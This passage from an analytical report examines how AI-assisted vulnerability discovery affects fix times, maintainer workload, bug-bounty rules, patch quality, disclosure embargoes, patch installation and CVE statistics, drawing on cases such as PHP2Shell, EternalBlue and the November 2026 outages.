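The time vendors take to fix a flaw has barely changed. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days. The median covers only flaws that were fixed, so it is compatible with the low share of bulk reports that maintainers fix.

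Suppose the vendor of the picture viewer receives 10 reports a month and fixes each one after 100 days. AI tools then raise the number of reports to 100 a month, but the same team still fixes only 10 of them, each after 100 days. The median time to fix among fixed reports is still 100 days, although the share of reports fixed has fallen from 100% to 10%. A median that included unfixed reports would reveal the problem, because more than half of all reports would still be waiting. Only a quarter of Anthropic's reviewed reports have been fixed, so nobody can yet say how long the median report will wait.

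The two sets of figures also cover different recipients. The Zero Day Initiative sends selected reports with a deadline, and none of the sampled advisories credits an AI system. Much of the bulk reporting goes to open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, so a stable median at the Zero Day Initiative is weak evidence that those maintainers are keeping up.

Lbath and colleagues' conclusion that vendors have kept meeting the deadline is generous. In a year with a median of 119 days, nearly half of the fixed cases took longer than that, and the median excludes cases without a fix. The most recent quarter had the highest median in the series, 148 days, but it covers only six weeks and 28 fixed cases, so the increase could be an early sign of strain or an accident of a small sample.

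Google Chrome's developers have become somewhat faster at fixing flaws reported by outsiders. The median time to a fix was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that name an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. The difference might be due to better evidence in those reports, more severe flaws or simpler repairs.

### The cost of an accepted fix

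A maintainer's time is limited, so a cheaper search does not necessarily produce more fixes. The model of Pesoli and colleagues makes this visible by adding the later steps to the cost of searching and checking:

cost per accepted fix = (search + checking + preparing the repair + review and release) / (candidates × share that are real).

Preparing a repair includes writing the patch and a test for it. Maintainers then have to review the change, decide its priority and release it. The work in both stages grows in proportion to the number of real flaws, so the amount per fix stays the same however efficient the search becomes.

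In the earlier invented example, a $2,000 search produced 100 candidates, half of them real. Checking each candidate took two hours at $100 an hour, so each real flaw cost $440 to find. If each flaw then takes eight hours to prepare a repair and six to review and release it, at the same rate, the total cost per fix is $1,840. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Assumption (invented) | Search | Checking | Repair | Review and release | Cost per fix |
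|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $40 | $400 | $800 | $600 | $1,840 |
| Search costs 90% less | $4 | $400 | $800 | $600 | $1,804 |
| A tool checks candidates for free | $40 | $0 | $800 | $600 | $1,440 |
| Preparing a repair takes one hour | $40 | $400 | $100 | $600 | $1,140 |
| Only 5% of candidates are real | $400 | $4,000 | $800 | $600 | $5,800 |

Cutting the price of the search by 90% lowers the cost of a fix by only 2%. Help with the repair saves far more, as long as the time saved isn't lost to a longer review. A drop in precision adds more to the cost than either improvement saves.

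The cheaper search can also increase the total cost. If the vendor still spends $2,000 but now gets 1,000 candidates, checking and fixing everything takes 9,000 hours instead of 900. A team with only 900 hours can still fix about 50 flaws, a tenth of the 500 real ones. If it checked every candidate before fixing any, it would run out of time with more than half of them unchecked.

A weakness of the formula is that it divides by the number of real flaws, which assumes that maintainers fix every one. If they fix only a quarter, each fix must cover the cost of searching and checking for four real flaws. That raises this part of the starting cost from $440 to $1,760 and the total to $3,160.

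Few real figures are available for the model. Pesoli and colleagues used Anthropic's earlier search of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, which produced 112 reports and 22 accepted vulnerabilities, or about five reports per vulnerability. (Carlini and colleagues call all 112 bugs real, but a real bug is not always a security flaw.) If each report took between half an hour and two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 cost between $5,600 and $56,000. Pesoli and colleagues assumed the search itself cost $5,000 to $20,000. The hours and prices are guesses, but they suggest that checking can easily cost as much as searching.

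### What maintainers receive

In open source, much of this work is unpaid. Pesoli and colleagues describe how much work one plausible report can create for a maintainer. He has to work through unfamiliar code, find out whether an attacker controls the input, check which versions are affected, try to reproduce the failure, consider the side effects of a patch and warn the projects that depend on his. A false report can take up much of the same time. Commercial security teams can budget time for this, but volunteers often give up nights and weekends to do it.

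The burden on maintainers can change, as it did at curl. In 2025 its maintainers had to read about twenty reports to find one real vulnerability. In January 2026 the project ended its bug bounty after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026). By October, curl's maintainer Daniel Stenberg observed that most of the flaws people were finding were of low or medium severity. Fixing a real flaw of this kind can add little to users' safety, but it still requires a patch, a review and a place in a release.

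With more accurate reports, a project therefore spends less of its time rejecting false claims and more of it making repairs. In the invented example, a false candidate takes two hours to handle and a real one takes sixteen, so the project's total work may increase when its reports become more accurate, although its users benefit much more from that work.

Individual accounts do not show how common curl's experience was, and wolfSSL's developers had few invalid reports to reject. Hendrix and Faler cite a report in The Register that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, saw signs in November 2026 that the surge of AI-prompted patches had peaked. That would relieve kernel developers, but other projects would still have to work through the reports already waiting.

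Pesoli and colleagues argue that the main cause of the problem is that many companies depend on open-source software but contribute little to maintaining it, while AI lets well-funded outsiders generate reports that unpaid maintainers have to handle. They say the term "AI slop" misses this cause. Lbath and colleagues similarly advise funders to pay for reviews and patches before paying for more findings. They describe this advice as their own deduction, which has not been tested against public records, but it agrees with the arithmetic of the cost model.

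### New rules for bug bounties

Bounty programmes have tried to reduce the number of worthless reports by tightening their rules for submission. Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties for many companies, reported that its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks, and in March 2026 it announced permanent bans for people who submit low-effort reports in bulk. In May, GitHub began requiring a working demonstration of each flaw. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment. Cantina takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam. The Node.js programme on HackerOne went further and blocked new researchers who had no record of valid reports.

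These rules can also deter good researchers. When the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, reviewers demanded proof that the keys worked. GitGuardian would have had to attack someone's system to get that proof, so its reports earned nothing. The maintainer of curl acknowledged, months before the project ended its bounty, that even reducing the reward would make the project less attractive to some highly skilled researchers.

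Oyama and colleagues model the trade-off as a race between researchers and attackers to find the same severe flaws. A vendor sets a bounty, and researchers take part only if they expect their earnings to exceed their costs. A stricter rule makes some researchers leave but does not affect attackers, who never send reports. Attackers then win more often, which costs the vendor money, but the vendor also saves money because it has fewer reports to check.

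In the model's main example, stricter rules reduce the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If checking reports costs nothing, the rules raise the vendor's total cost from 13.10 to 14.28 units. If the burden of checking is 0.20 units, they raise it only from 14.95 to 15.01. Since the saving from the rules grows in proportion to the burden, they lower the total cost once the burden exceeds about 0.21. That exact number has no meaning outside the model, but the model usefully shows that such a threshold exists and is higher for vendors who would lose more in an attack.

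The model probably understates the benefit of the rules because it represents them only as a burden that drives away experts, whereas the platforms introduced them to stop worthless reports from non-experts. The result also assumes that the vendor leaves its bounty unchanged. In the example, a vendor that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains from stricter rules, because it can reduce the number of researchers by lowering the bounty. Real programmes could settle the question by publishing how many valid and invalid reports they received before and after a rule changed. Lbath and colleagues found two bounty programmes that had begun to require proof with each report, but no measurements of the effect.

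### Whether the fix works

Li and Paxson's 2017 study found that 7% of the security fixes that projects had adopted did not fully remove the vulnerability. People wrote those fixes before language models could help, so the figure is a useful baseline for AI-written patches. The comparison is rough because many studies of AI-written patches test ones that no maintainer has seen.

How good AI-written patches look depends on who checks them. In experiments on flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, human reviewers rejected 46 of 110 patches that had passed every automatic check. But Lbath and colleagues cite an agent that backports kernel fixes, meaning it adapts them to older versions, and maintainers merged every backport that the agent's developers submitted. Backporting is easier than writing a new patch because a person has already worked out how to remove the flaw. For Patch the Planet, maintainers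 merged 69% of the submitted patches.

That 69% is a share of patches, while the programme's 24% is a share of reports fixed, so the two figures are compatible. If each merged patch fixed one report, the 506 fixes correspond to at most about 730 submitted patches for 2,118 reports, and about two-thirds of the reports would have reached maintainers without a patch. A finder who sends a patch with the report could save the maintainer the eight hours of repair work in the invented example, but a patch that looks right and is wrong could take him longer to deal with than writing his own.

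Automated review helps only partly. On one benchmark, a language model judging security fixes agreed with careful human review 85% of the time. Suppose 70 of 100 patches are correct and the model judges correct and incorrect patches with the same 85% accuracy. It accepts about 60 correct patches and 4 or 5 wrong ones, so about 7% of accepted patches are wrong. This is similar to the failure rate Li and Paxson found among human fixes. However, the model also rejects about 10 correct patches, and the benchmark may be easier than real software. Few organisations report how many of their AI-written patches fail after release.

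### Time to installation

Once the vendor releases a fix, how quickly it is installed depends on people who had no part in writing it. In an enterprise, the patch gap can last more than six months. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 8.4 million vulnerable computers in which even silent updates took 27 days to reach half of the machines, compared with 41 days for updates that users had to install themselves.

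A fix to a library takes an extra step to reach users. If thirty programs contain the viewer's title-reading code, each program's maintainers have to adopt the corrected version before its users can install it. In one study, most projects kept outdated libraries. Automated services propose updates to maintainers. In another study, projects accepted 65% of the proposed security updates, and 3% of the updates broke the build, so the program no longer compiled or passed its tests. At that rate, a company that installs 100 independent updates has a 95% chance that at least one will break something.

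Organisations do not always install even the most urgent fixes. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon report that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Some are now spending heavily to catch up. Hendrix and Faler cite a CNBC report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

### The outages of November 2026

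Installing fixes quickly has its own risks. In one week of November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, attributed them to organisations patching and upgrading vulnerable old systems, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). Senator Mark Warner blamed pressure from AI-driven discovery to patch everything at once. The operators' own explanations support these claims for at most a few of the outages.

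The evidence that hurried patching caused an outage is strongest for the NSA. An alert in October about flaws in PHP, a language that powers many websites, led to urgent updates. According to HeadTopics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott*, Clayton said that some systems, including the NSA's, did not come back up properly after this patching. The agency mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, also suspected that multiple patches had caused the failure, according to Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*.

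The fix that led to Microsoft's outage was not rushed. Engineers rolled it out over several weeks, starting in July, to the servers that direct traffic to Microsoft 365. It ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage*. On 12 November, Microsoft's systems moved Teams traffic onto these servers while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service. The extra load triggered a hidden defect in the fix, and some servers stopped responding. Their traffic moved to the others and overloaded them too. Email was down for almost 24 hours.

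Microsoft had tested the change under load, but mostly on machines with fewer processor cores, where the defect was less severe. A slow rollout did not reveal the defect either, because the dangerous combination of load and missing capacity had not yet occurred. *Microsoft Outage Explained* (International Business Times Australia) reports that Microsoft attributed the outage to an earlier network capacity upgrade and said it was unrelated to "cyber or AI". Microsoft did not immediately say what the July change was meant to fix, so it may have had a security purpose, but its timing rules out a response to the PHP alert.

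The FAA's failure began with new network equipment. On 13 November, a technician for the contractor L3Harris tried to install a router on a faulty fibre-optic line. According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, the FAA's administrator told Congress that the technician forced the installation through and the resulting flood of messages spread through the network. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that L3Harris instead emphasised an incompatibility between two types of router. Neither explanation involves a security patch. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update, but neither company gave enough detail to show whether it had been fixing a vulnerability.

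One executive told the Los Angeles Times that so many failures in a week were too improbable to be a coincidence. That depends on how often such failures normally occur. If, to use invented numbers, 500 organisations are large enough to make the news and each has a serious outage once every two years, an average week would have about five. Without real numbers, the cluster of failures is poor evidence of a common cause.

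An earlier outage is much clearer evidence that a rushed defence can cause damage. In December 2025, Cloudflare changed a security tool to protect customers against a flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. According to the company's own account, *Code Orange* (2025), the change reached data centres in hundreds of cities at once and triggered a failure that affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare then decided to introduce such changes gradually, as it already did with new software. If it had started with 1% of the network and watched for an hour, the failure would have reached far fewer customers, but the rest would have gone without the new protection for that hour.

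## When a discovery keeps attackers out and when it helps them

Publishing a fix protects everyone who installs it, but it also shows attackers how to attack systems that haven't been updated. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), the security researcher Eric Rescorla asked when the protection outweighs that risk.

### Rescorla's comparison

If a researcher reports the picture viewer's flaw, attackers can use it against some users between disclosure and installation. If she keeps quiet, attackers may never find it, and then it does no harm. But if they do find it, they can use it in secret until someone notices. The flaw then becomes public anyway, and users who are slow to install the fix suffer the same attacks as in the first case. Reporting therefore reduces harm only if

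p × (harm in secret + harm after disclosure) > harm after disclosure,

where p is the chance that attackers would otherwise find the flaw while people still use the software.

Suppose people will use the viewer for another five years. If other parties rediscover 5.7% of such flaws each year, the chance that this one stays hidden for all five years is 0.943^5 = 0.75, so p is about 25%. If they rediscover 50% a year, p is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. Suppose also that secret attacks would cause 400 break-ins. The harm after disclosure depends on how quickly users install the fix, so the table shows three invented values for that harm.

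| Installation | Break-ins if she reports the flaw | Expected break-ins if she doesn't, at 5.7% a year | Expected break-ins if she doesn't, at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 | 109 | 417 |
| Moderate | 100 | 127 | 484 |
| Slow | 300 | 178 | 678 |

At 50% a year, reporting is better in every row. At 5.7%, it is much better if users install the fix quickly, barely better if they install it at a moderate pace, and worse if they install it slowly. The first row applies to a vendor that finds flaws in its own program and updates every copy automatically, while the last row may apply to a researcher who finds a flaw in a library that thirty other programs have copied.

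The comparison leaves out some benefits of reporting. A report can lead developers to remove a whole class of flaws, as Mozilla did when it redesigned Firefox to close off one route out of the sandbox. The comparison also assumes p is the same for every flaw, although a flaw that was easy for the researcher to find is probably easy for attackers to find too. Still, people who disagree about disclosure can use the formula to see what they need to measure, and p is the hardest quantity to measure.

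### Two estimates of rediscovery

The figure of 5.7% comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND. They obtained data on more than 200 exploits that a private group had built between 2002 and 2016, and checked which of the underlying vulnerabilities had since become public. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a much higher estimate in *Taking Stock* (2017). Using more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, they estimated that at least two parties independently report 15 to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year, which would give a p of 56 to 67% over five years.

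Much of the gap exists because the two teams counted different kinds of flaws. RAND's exploits came from a group that profited from flaws nobody else knew about, so the group had reason to prefer obscure ones. Herr and colleagues studied popular programs, where many people were searching the same code, partly because some of the owners pay for reports. RAND's figure is therefore the better guide to a secret stockpile, while the higher figure from Herr and colleagues is the better guide to flaws that researchers ordinarily report.

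Neither team could measure how often attackers rediscover flaws that researchers have already found. Attackers don't file duplicate reports, and RAND could count a rediscovery only once it was public. The 25% may be too low even by RAND's own data. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before public disclosure. If the risk of disclosure were constant, about half would become public within five years.

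### Why similar tools find the same flaws

Both estimates cover flaws found by people and fuzzers, before language models could search for them. Suppose the viewer has 1,000 flaws, all equally hard to find, and two parties find 20 each. On average, they will share 20 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.4 flaws. If both use an AI model that can find only 50 of the flaws, the average rises to 20 × 20 / 50 = 8. Similar tools can therefore cause many more collisions, even if the program has plenty of other flaws.

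The duplicates among Anthropic's reports suggest that this happens. The number of searchers has also grown. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 distinct finders in the CVE records of January to October 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, although fewer than half of the records name a finder.

Popular programs attract a disproportionate share of this attention. The PHP Foundation, which supports the programming language PHP, reported in *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (June 2026) that many people like to try their new security tools on PHP. All of this suggests that rediscovery has become more common, at least in such programs, but nobody has published a new yearly rate. The 50% in the example is only an illustration.

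### Three finders of the same PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server. PHP runs on about 70% of websites. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* explains that one flaw arises when PHP runs out of memory while preparing a request's data and the clean-up code then handles the half-finished result as if it were complete.

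PHP received the first report on 1 August, and a second team independently found the flaws later that month, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Lbath and colleagues count three reports within six weeks. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, WIRED named the finders as the security company Calif, followed by OpenAI and Google's security company Wiz, all using AI tools. Calif was working within OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, so Wiz's discovery is better evidence of independent rediscovery than OpenAI's.

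PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying memory problem since 2024 but had not considered it urgent, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. A Wiz researcher told WIRED that an attacker could not have used it, "at least, not a human one." This makes p hard to estimate from past data, because a flaw that was too difficult to exploit when maintainers decided to leave it may become practical to exploit two years later.

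The fix came 81 days after the first report, within the usual 90 days, but the flaws did not stay secret that long. Amazon runs decoy computers, called honeypots, to observe attackers. On 17 October one of them recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell from an anonymised address, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Amazon inferred that the sender was an attacker but did not know how the sender had learned of the flaws. The sender may have rediscovered them or been told by someone who knew about them.

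The executive director of the PHP Foundation said no exploitation had been reported before the fix, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. Her statement is compatible with Amazon's account if she meant successful attacks, since Amazon recorded attempts and could not tell whether they would have worked on real systems.

Fastly, which protects websites, combined the PHP Foundation's account of the final day with its own traffic records. All times are UTC.

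| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE identifiers circulate online without technical details |
| 19:30 | PHP announces the coming fix and moves it forward a day, to 14:00 on 21 October |
| about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its working exploit by mistake, then deletes it |
| about 23:00 | Confidential advice to operators of critical infrastructure may leak |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
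| 07:41 | The security company Chainguard releases software that contains the fix |
| 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

By 14:00, more than 100 internet addresses had used tools named after the flaws. The name alone does not show that a tool worked or that its user meant harm. About a third of such traffic up to midday on 22 October carried labels describing it as defensive.

Chainguard's chief executive said he broke the embargo because attackers were already using the flaw. Others dispute this, and he conceded that how much evidence justifies such a step is a "grey area", according to Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*, a Romanian account based on POLITICO's reporting. His argument fits Rescorla's comparison, because secrecy is of little use once attackers know about the flaw. But his release gave any attacker who did not yet know about it six hours' access to the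 fix before most users could install it.

About three weeks later, there had been millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. One reason may be that modern systems place a program's code at random positions in memory, which makes a reliable exploit hard to build, according to a researcher cited in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*. Defenders' efforts to avoid attacks also caused harm after disclosure. The UK alone took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution.

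The case is good evidence that several researchers can find the same serious flaw during one embargo. It can't show how often this happens, since the collision and the leak are the reason people noticed the case.

### What an embargo can still do

If the rediscovery rate is 50% a year instead of 5.7%, the risk of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo rises from 1.4% to 16%. At the higher rate, a 7-day embargo has a risk of 1.3%, almost the same as a 90-day embargo at the lower rate. If AI tools have raised rediscovery this much, maintainers can keep the old level of safety only by releasing fixes about thirteen times faster.

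Leaks add to the risk. If 50 organisations know about a flaw and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. Leaks can happen without bad faith. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant who posted the PHP identifiers on a public forum said his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her own contact had told her the same. Early notice still protects people. Cloudflare said it had deployed firewall rules against the PHP flaws about nine hours before the fix became public, including for non-paying customers.

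Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* defends embargoes and criticizes the competition to publish first, in which one company gains publicity while other companies' customers are exposed for hours. Its argument about leaks is convincing, but companies that keep an embargo can't prevent someone outside the group from finding the flaw.

Open-source projects have a further difficulty because they write their fixes in public. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns that a public change titled "fix SQL injection in login handler" discloses the flaw, and tells maintainers to keep fixes off public branches until release. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can now build a working exploit from even smaller clues, and concludes that projects need to fix and release faster.

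The Linux kernel project requires reporters to treat bugs found with AI as public. If an attacker with the same tools has probably found the bug too, keeping it secret mainly delays the repair. Working on it in public also lets the next person who finds it see that it is already known.

Whether public repair gives attackers less time to use a bug depends on whether and when they would find it themselves. Suppose a private repair takes 30 days and a public one takes 10, because more people can help. If attackers find the bug at a random moment during the private repair, they have 15 days on average to use it. If they read about it in public, they have all 10 days. Public repair therefore gives them less time on average only if their chance of finding the bug within the 30 days is above two-thirds. If they have a 50% chance of finding it in a year, their chance in 30 days is only 5.5%. But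 if they find it on the same day as the researchers, they have 30 days under private repair and 10 under public repair, so the kernel's rule is clearly better.

The rule therefore makes sense if attackers search as quickly as honest researchers do. The developers' experience with duplicate reports suggests this but can't establish it. Keeping the reproducer private strengthens the case for the rule, since attackers then have to do some of the work themselves. For a severe bug that only one person has reported, a short embargo still looks safer.

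### Whether flaws run out

Disclosure has a lasting benefit if researchers can remove most of the flaws in a program. If the viewer has 50 flaws and researchers remove 20 a year, attackers will soon have few left to find. If it has 1,000, removing 20 a year makes almost no difference, and most of the flaws attackers find will be unknown to researchers. Rescorla found no clear sign that the rate of discovery was declining in the four operating systems he studied. He therefore doubted the value of searching, since he thought that with so many flaws left, attackers were unlikely to find the same one as a researcher.

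Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They followed OpenBSD through fifteen releases over 7.5 years and separated flaws already present at the start from those that arrived with later code. Of the reported flaws, 62% had been there from the start. There was strong statistical evidence that people found these older flaws less often over time, but the decline was slow. Half of them took at least 2.6 years to be found.

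A falling rate of discovery can mean that few flaws remain or that the methods in use can't find the rest. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 was in the code during most of Ozment and Schechter's study. One flaw doesn't refute the decline they reported, but it shows that two more decades of audits by people and fuzzers had not found every flaw.

Records from 2026 are consistent with this. Lbath and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many reports per month of severe flaws at least ten years old from July to October as in 2025. Most of this increase reflected a general rise in reports. Among flaws of known age, the share that were this old grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Outside the Linux kernel, only 2 to 3% of records have a known age, so the finding may not hold for software in general.

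PHP is again an example. In May, a researcher at Calif described a 21-year-old flaw (Ryan A., *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP*, 2026). PHP2Shell followed in October. Days after the fix, PHP's security team disclosed another flaw, which attackers could use only in an unusual configuration (TechRadar, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*). In November, the company depthfirst used AI to find one more, which could give a stranger control of a server (The Blaze, *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open*, 2026). Publicity about each flaw probably led more people to search for others, so the sequence is weak evidence of how many remain.

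Some practitioners nevertheless expect the surge to end once AI tools have searched existing code. Both sides could be partly right. If a model can find only 50 of the viewer's 1,000 flaws, its users will often find the same ones and will soon have found all 50. A better model may then find another 100. Frequent rediscovery would therefore show that one generation of tools has few flaws left to find, even though the program still has hundreds.

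### Exploits built from public fixes

Attackers don't need to rediscover a flaw if they can learn it from the fix. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Lbath et al., Anthropic, June 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI model Mythos Preview started from public fixes and wrote exploits for browser engines within hours. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 developed attacks against all six Firefox versions in the test, using only the information that was public when each version came out.

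The second result is more worrying because anyone can run that model and no company can withdraw it. Both experiments concern browsers, whose makers publish their code and update most users automatically. An exploit for a browser's engine also usually leaves the attacker confined to the browser's sandbox, so the results do not show that the attacker could take over a computer within hours.

When most machines update slowly, a much faster exploit increases exposure only moderately. Suppose silent updates reach half of the remaining machines every 27 days, a rate based on the study of 8.4 million computers. If an exploit appears 14 days after the fix, 70% of machines are still vulnerable, and the average exposure from then on, across all machines, is 27 days. If the exploit appears after half a day, 99% are vulnerable and the average exposure is 38 days, about 40% longer. Halving the update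 time to 13.5 days would reduce that exposure to 19 days, more than offsetting the faster exploit, although updating twice as quickly may be much harder than it sounds.

Software that gets no fix stays exposed indefinitely. When PHP2Shell became public, about 73% of PHP installations were running versions that no longer received ordinary updates, according to Tom's Hardware. The PHP project published limited fixes for some of those versions, but the owners of the installations had to know about the fixes and apply them.

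### EternalBlue and other withheld findings

A finder can also keep a flaw secret to use it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) did this with a flaw in Windows file sharing, for which it built an exploit called EternalBlue. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years. After a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained NSA tools, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. The group published the exploit a month later.

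On 12 May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread the ransomware WannaCry to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In June, other attackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, a destructive program that US officials blamed for about $10 billion of damage. Microsoft had released a fix 59 days before WannaCry for the versions of Windows that most of its victims ran, so slow installation was an immediate cause. But if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, the victims would have had more than five years to install a fix.

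For such a case, Rescorla's formula must also include the benefit of secrecy and the chance of theft. The benefit here is the intelligence that the NSA collected, which outsiders can't measure. If other parties rediscover 5.7% of flaws a year and thieves or leakers expose another 5%, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that a flaw gets out within five years rises from 25% to 42%. A stockpile increases the danger because one theft can expose every flaw in it.

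Using an exploit can also reveal it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a group called Buckeye had used variants of NSA-linked tools by March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published their versions. Symantec thought Buckeye might have observed an attack that used the tools and copied them, in which case it would not have needed a leak or a discovery of its own.

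A company can also build up a stockpile unintentionally. By November 2026, Anthropic held more than 30,000 candidate vulnerabilities that it had not reported, mainly because nobody had checked them yet. Anyone who stole the list could check them with their own AI model. Searching faster than people can verify the results and fix the defects therefore creates a risk, even if the searcher eventually reports everything.

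### The head start from restricting a model

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that defenders could search for vulnerabilities first. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 for anyone to download. Anthropic tested both models on flaws in browser engines. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, according to Lbath and colleagues. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, two equally good models would differ by at least this much by chance about 40% of the time. So on this benchmark the defenders' head start lasted about four months.

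Other measurements give longer delays. On twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models matched the scores of closed ones about 8 months later (range 5 to 10). The UK AI Security Institute and Epoch AI put the delay at 4 to 7 months. The first open-weight system to find flaws in real software with an expert's precision came nearly 14 months after the first system of any kind to do so. That figure is an upper limit because it is based on publication dates, and attackers may have used the models earlier without publishing anything.

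The value of a head start depends on how much defenders can repair before it ends. Suppose a partner finds a flaw on the first day and reports it, and the vendor takes 110 days to release a fix, which is typical of the Zero Day Initiative's cases. If silent updates then reach half of the remaining machines every 27 days, half of users have the fix about four and a half months after the discovery, and 90% have it after six and a half. Enterprises that take six months to update 90% of their machines reach that level after more than nine months. A four-month lead is too short to reach any of these levels, while an eight-month lead is long enough for 90% of users with silent updates but not for 90% of those enterprises' machines.

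Defenders who can repair their own code do much better. Mozilla had fixed the 271 flaws Mythos Preview found well before GLM-5.3 appeared. Restricting access to Mythos Preview also gave open-source maintainers some protection, since attackers without access had to use weaker models in the meantime. But roughly 4,500 of Anthropic's reports to maintainers still had no patch in November, and by then anyone could download a model that might find some of the same flaws.

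## What public records show about attacks

If defenders find flaws first, attackers should eventually have fewer left to use. Public records offer only indirect evidence of this, because they count disclosed flaws and flaws that attackers were seen using, but not the attacks that repairs prevented.

### Twice as many records

Lbath and colleagues took a copy of the CVE List on 31 October 2026 and counted the records published from January to October of each year. The number rose from 39,638 in 2025 to 89,749 in 2026. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. Hendrix and Faler cite a report in The Register that the year's total passed 100,000 on 13 November.

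Two-thirds of the increase came from six organisations that issue identifiers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Chrome and Microsoft. Vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many records for their own software as in 2025, while third parties such as researchers and bounty programmes issued 1.6 times as many. Lbath and colleagues infer that the owners of code have gained the most from AI so far. Their inference is reasonable, but the number of records also depends on how organisations publish them. Mozilla covered 316 Firefox bugs with three records, so if it stopped grouping bugs it would add hundreds of records without finding anything new.

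The share of flaws rated severe has also risen, from 46% of scored records in 2025 to 56% from July to October 2026. Lbath and colleagues count a flaw as severe if it scores 7 or more on the usual scale, using the issuer's score or, if there is none, one from CISA or the US National Vulnerability Database. A change in who issues records does not explain the rise, because the share reached 57% when they held the mix of issuers fixed. With the mix fixed, the share had already risen from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024, so the trend began before the surge. To count the decade-old flaws mentioned earlier, they dated each flaw, where they could, by the release that introduced it.

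### Which tool found the flaw

Few records show how the flaw was found. In 2025, 268 records listed an AI system as the finder, compared with 2,290 from January to October 2026. That growth accounts for only 4 to 5% of the total increase. AI's true contribution is probably much larger, because only 43% of the 2026 records name any finder, and a researcher who used an AI tool may credit only herself.

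The share of records naming an AI system stayed between 2.4 and 2.8% in every quarter of the year, while the monthly total nearly quadrupled. If AI tools caused the surge and finders credited them as often as before, that share should have grown. Finders may have become less likely to name their tools, or AI's share of discoveries may have been fairly steady. Indirect evidence points to AI. First-time finders received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025, after their share had fallen every year since 2022. Easier tools are an obvious reason for newcomers to start looking for flaws, though there could be others.

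### From record to listed attack

CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities shows no matching change in attackers' speed. Lbath and colleagues found that, among flaws CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. For 2026 they used only records published by mid-July, so that CISA had at least 104 days to list each flaw. Public exploit code did not appear sooner either, with a median delay of 5 days in 2026 compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

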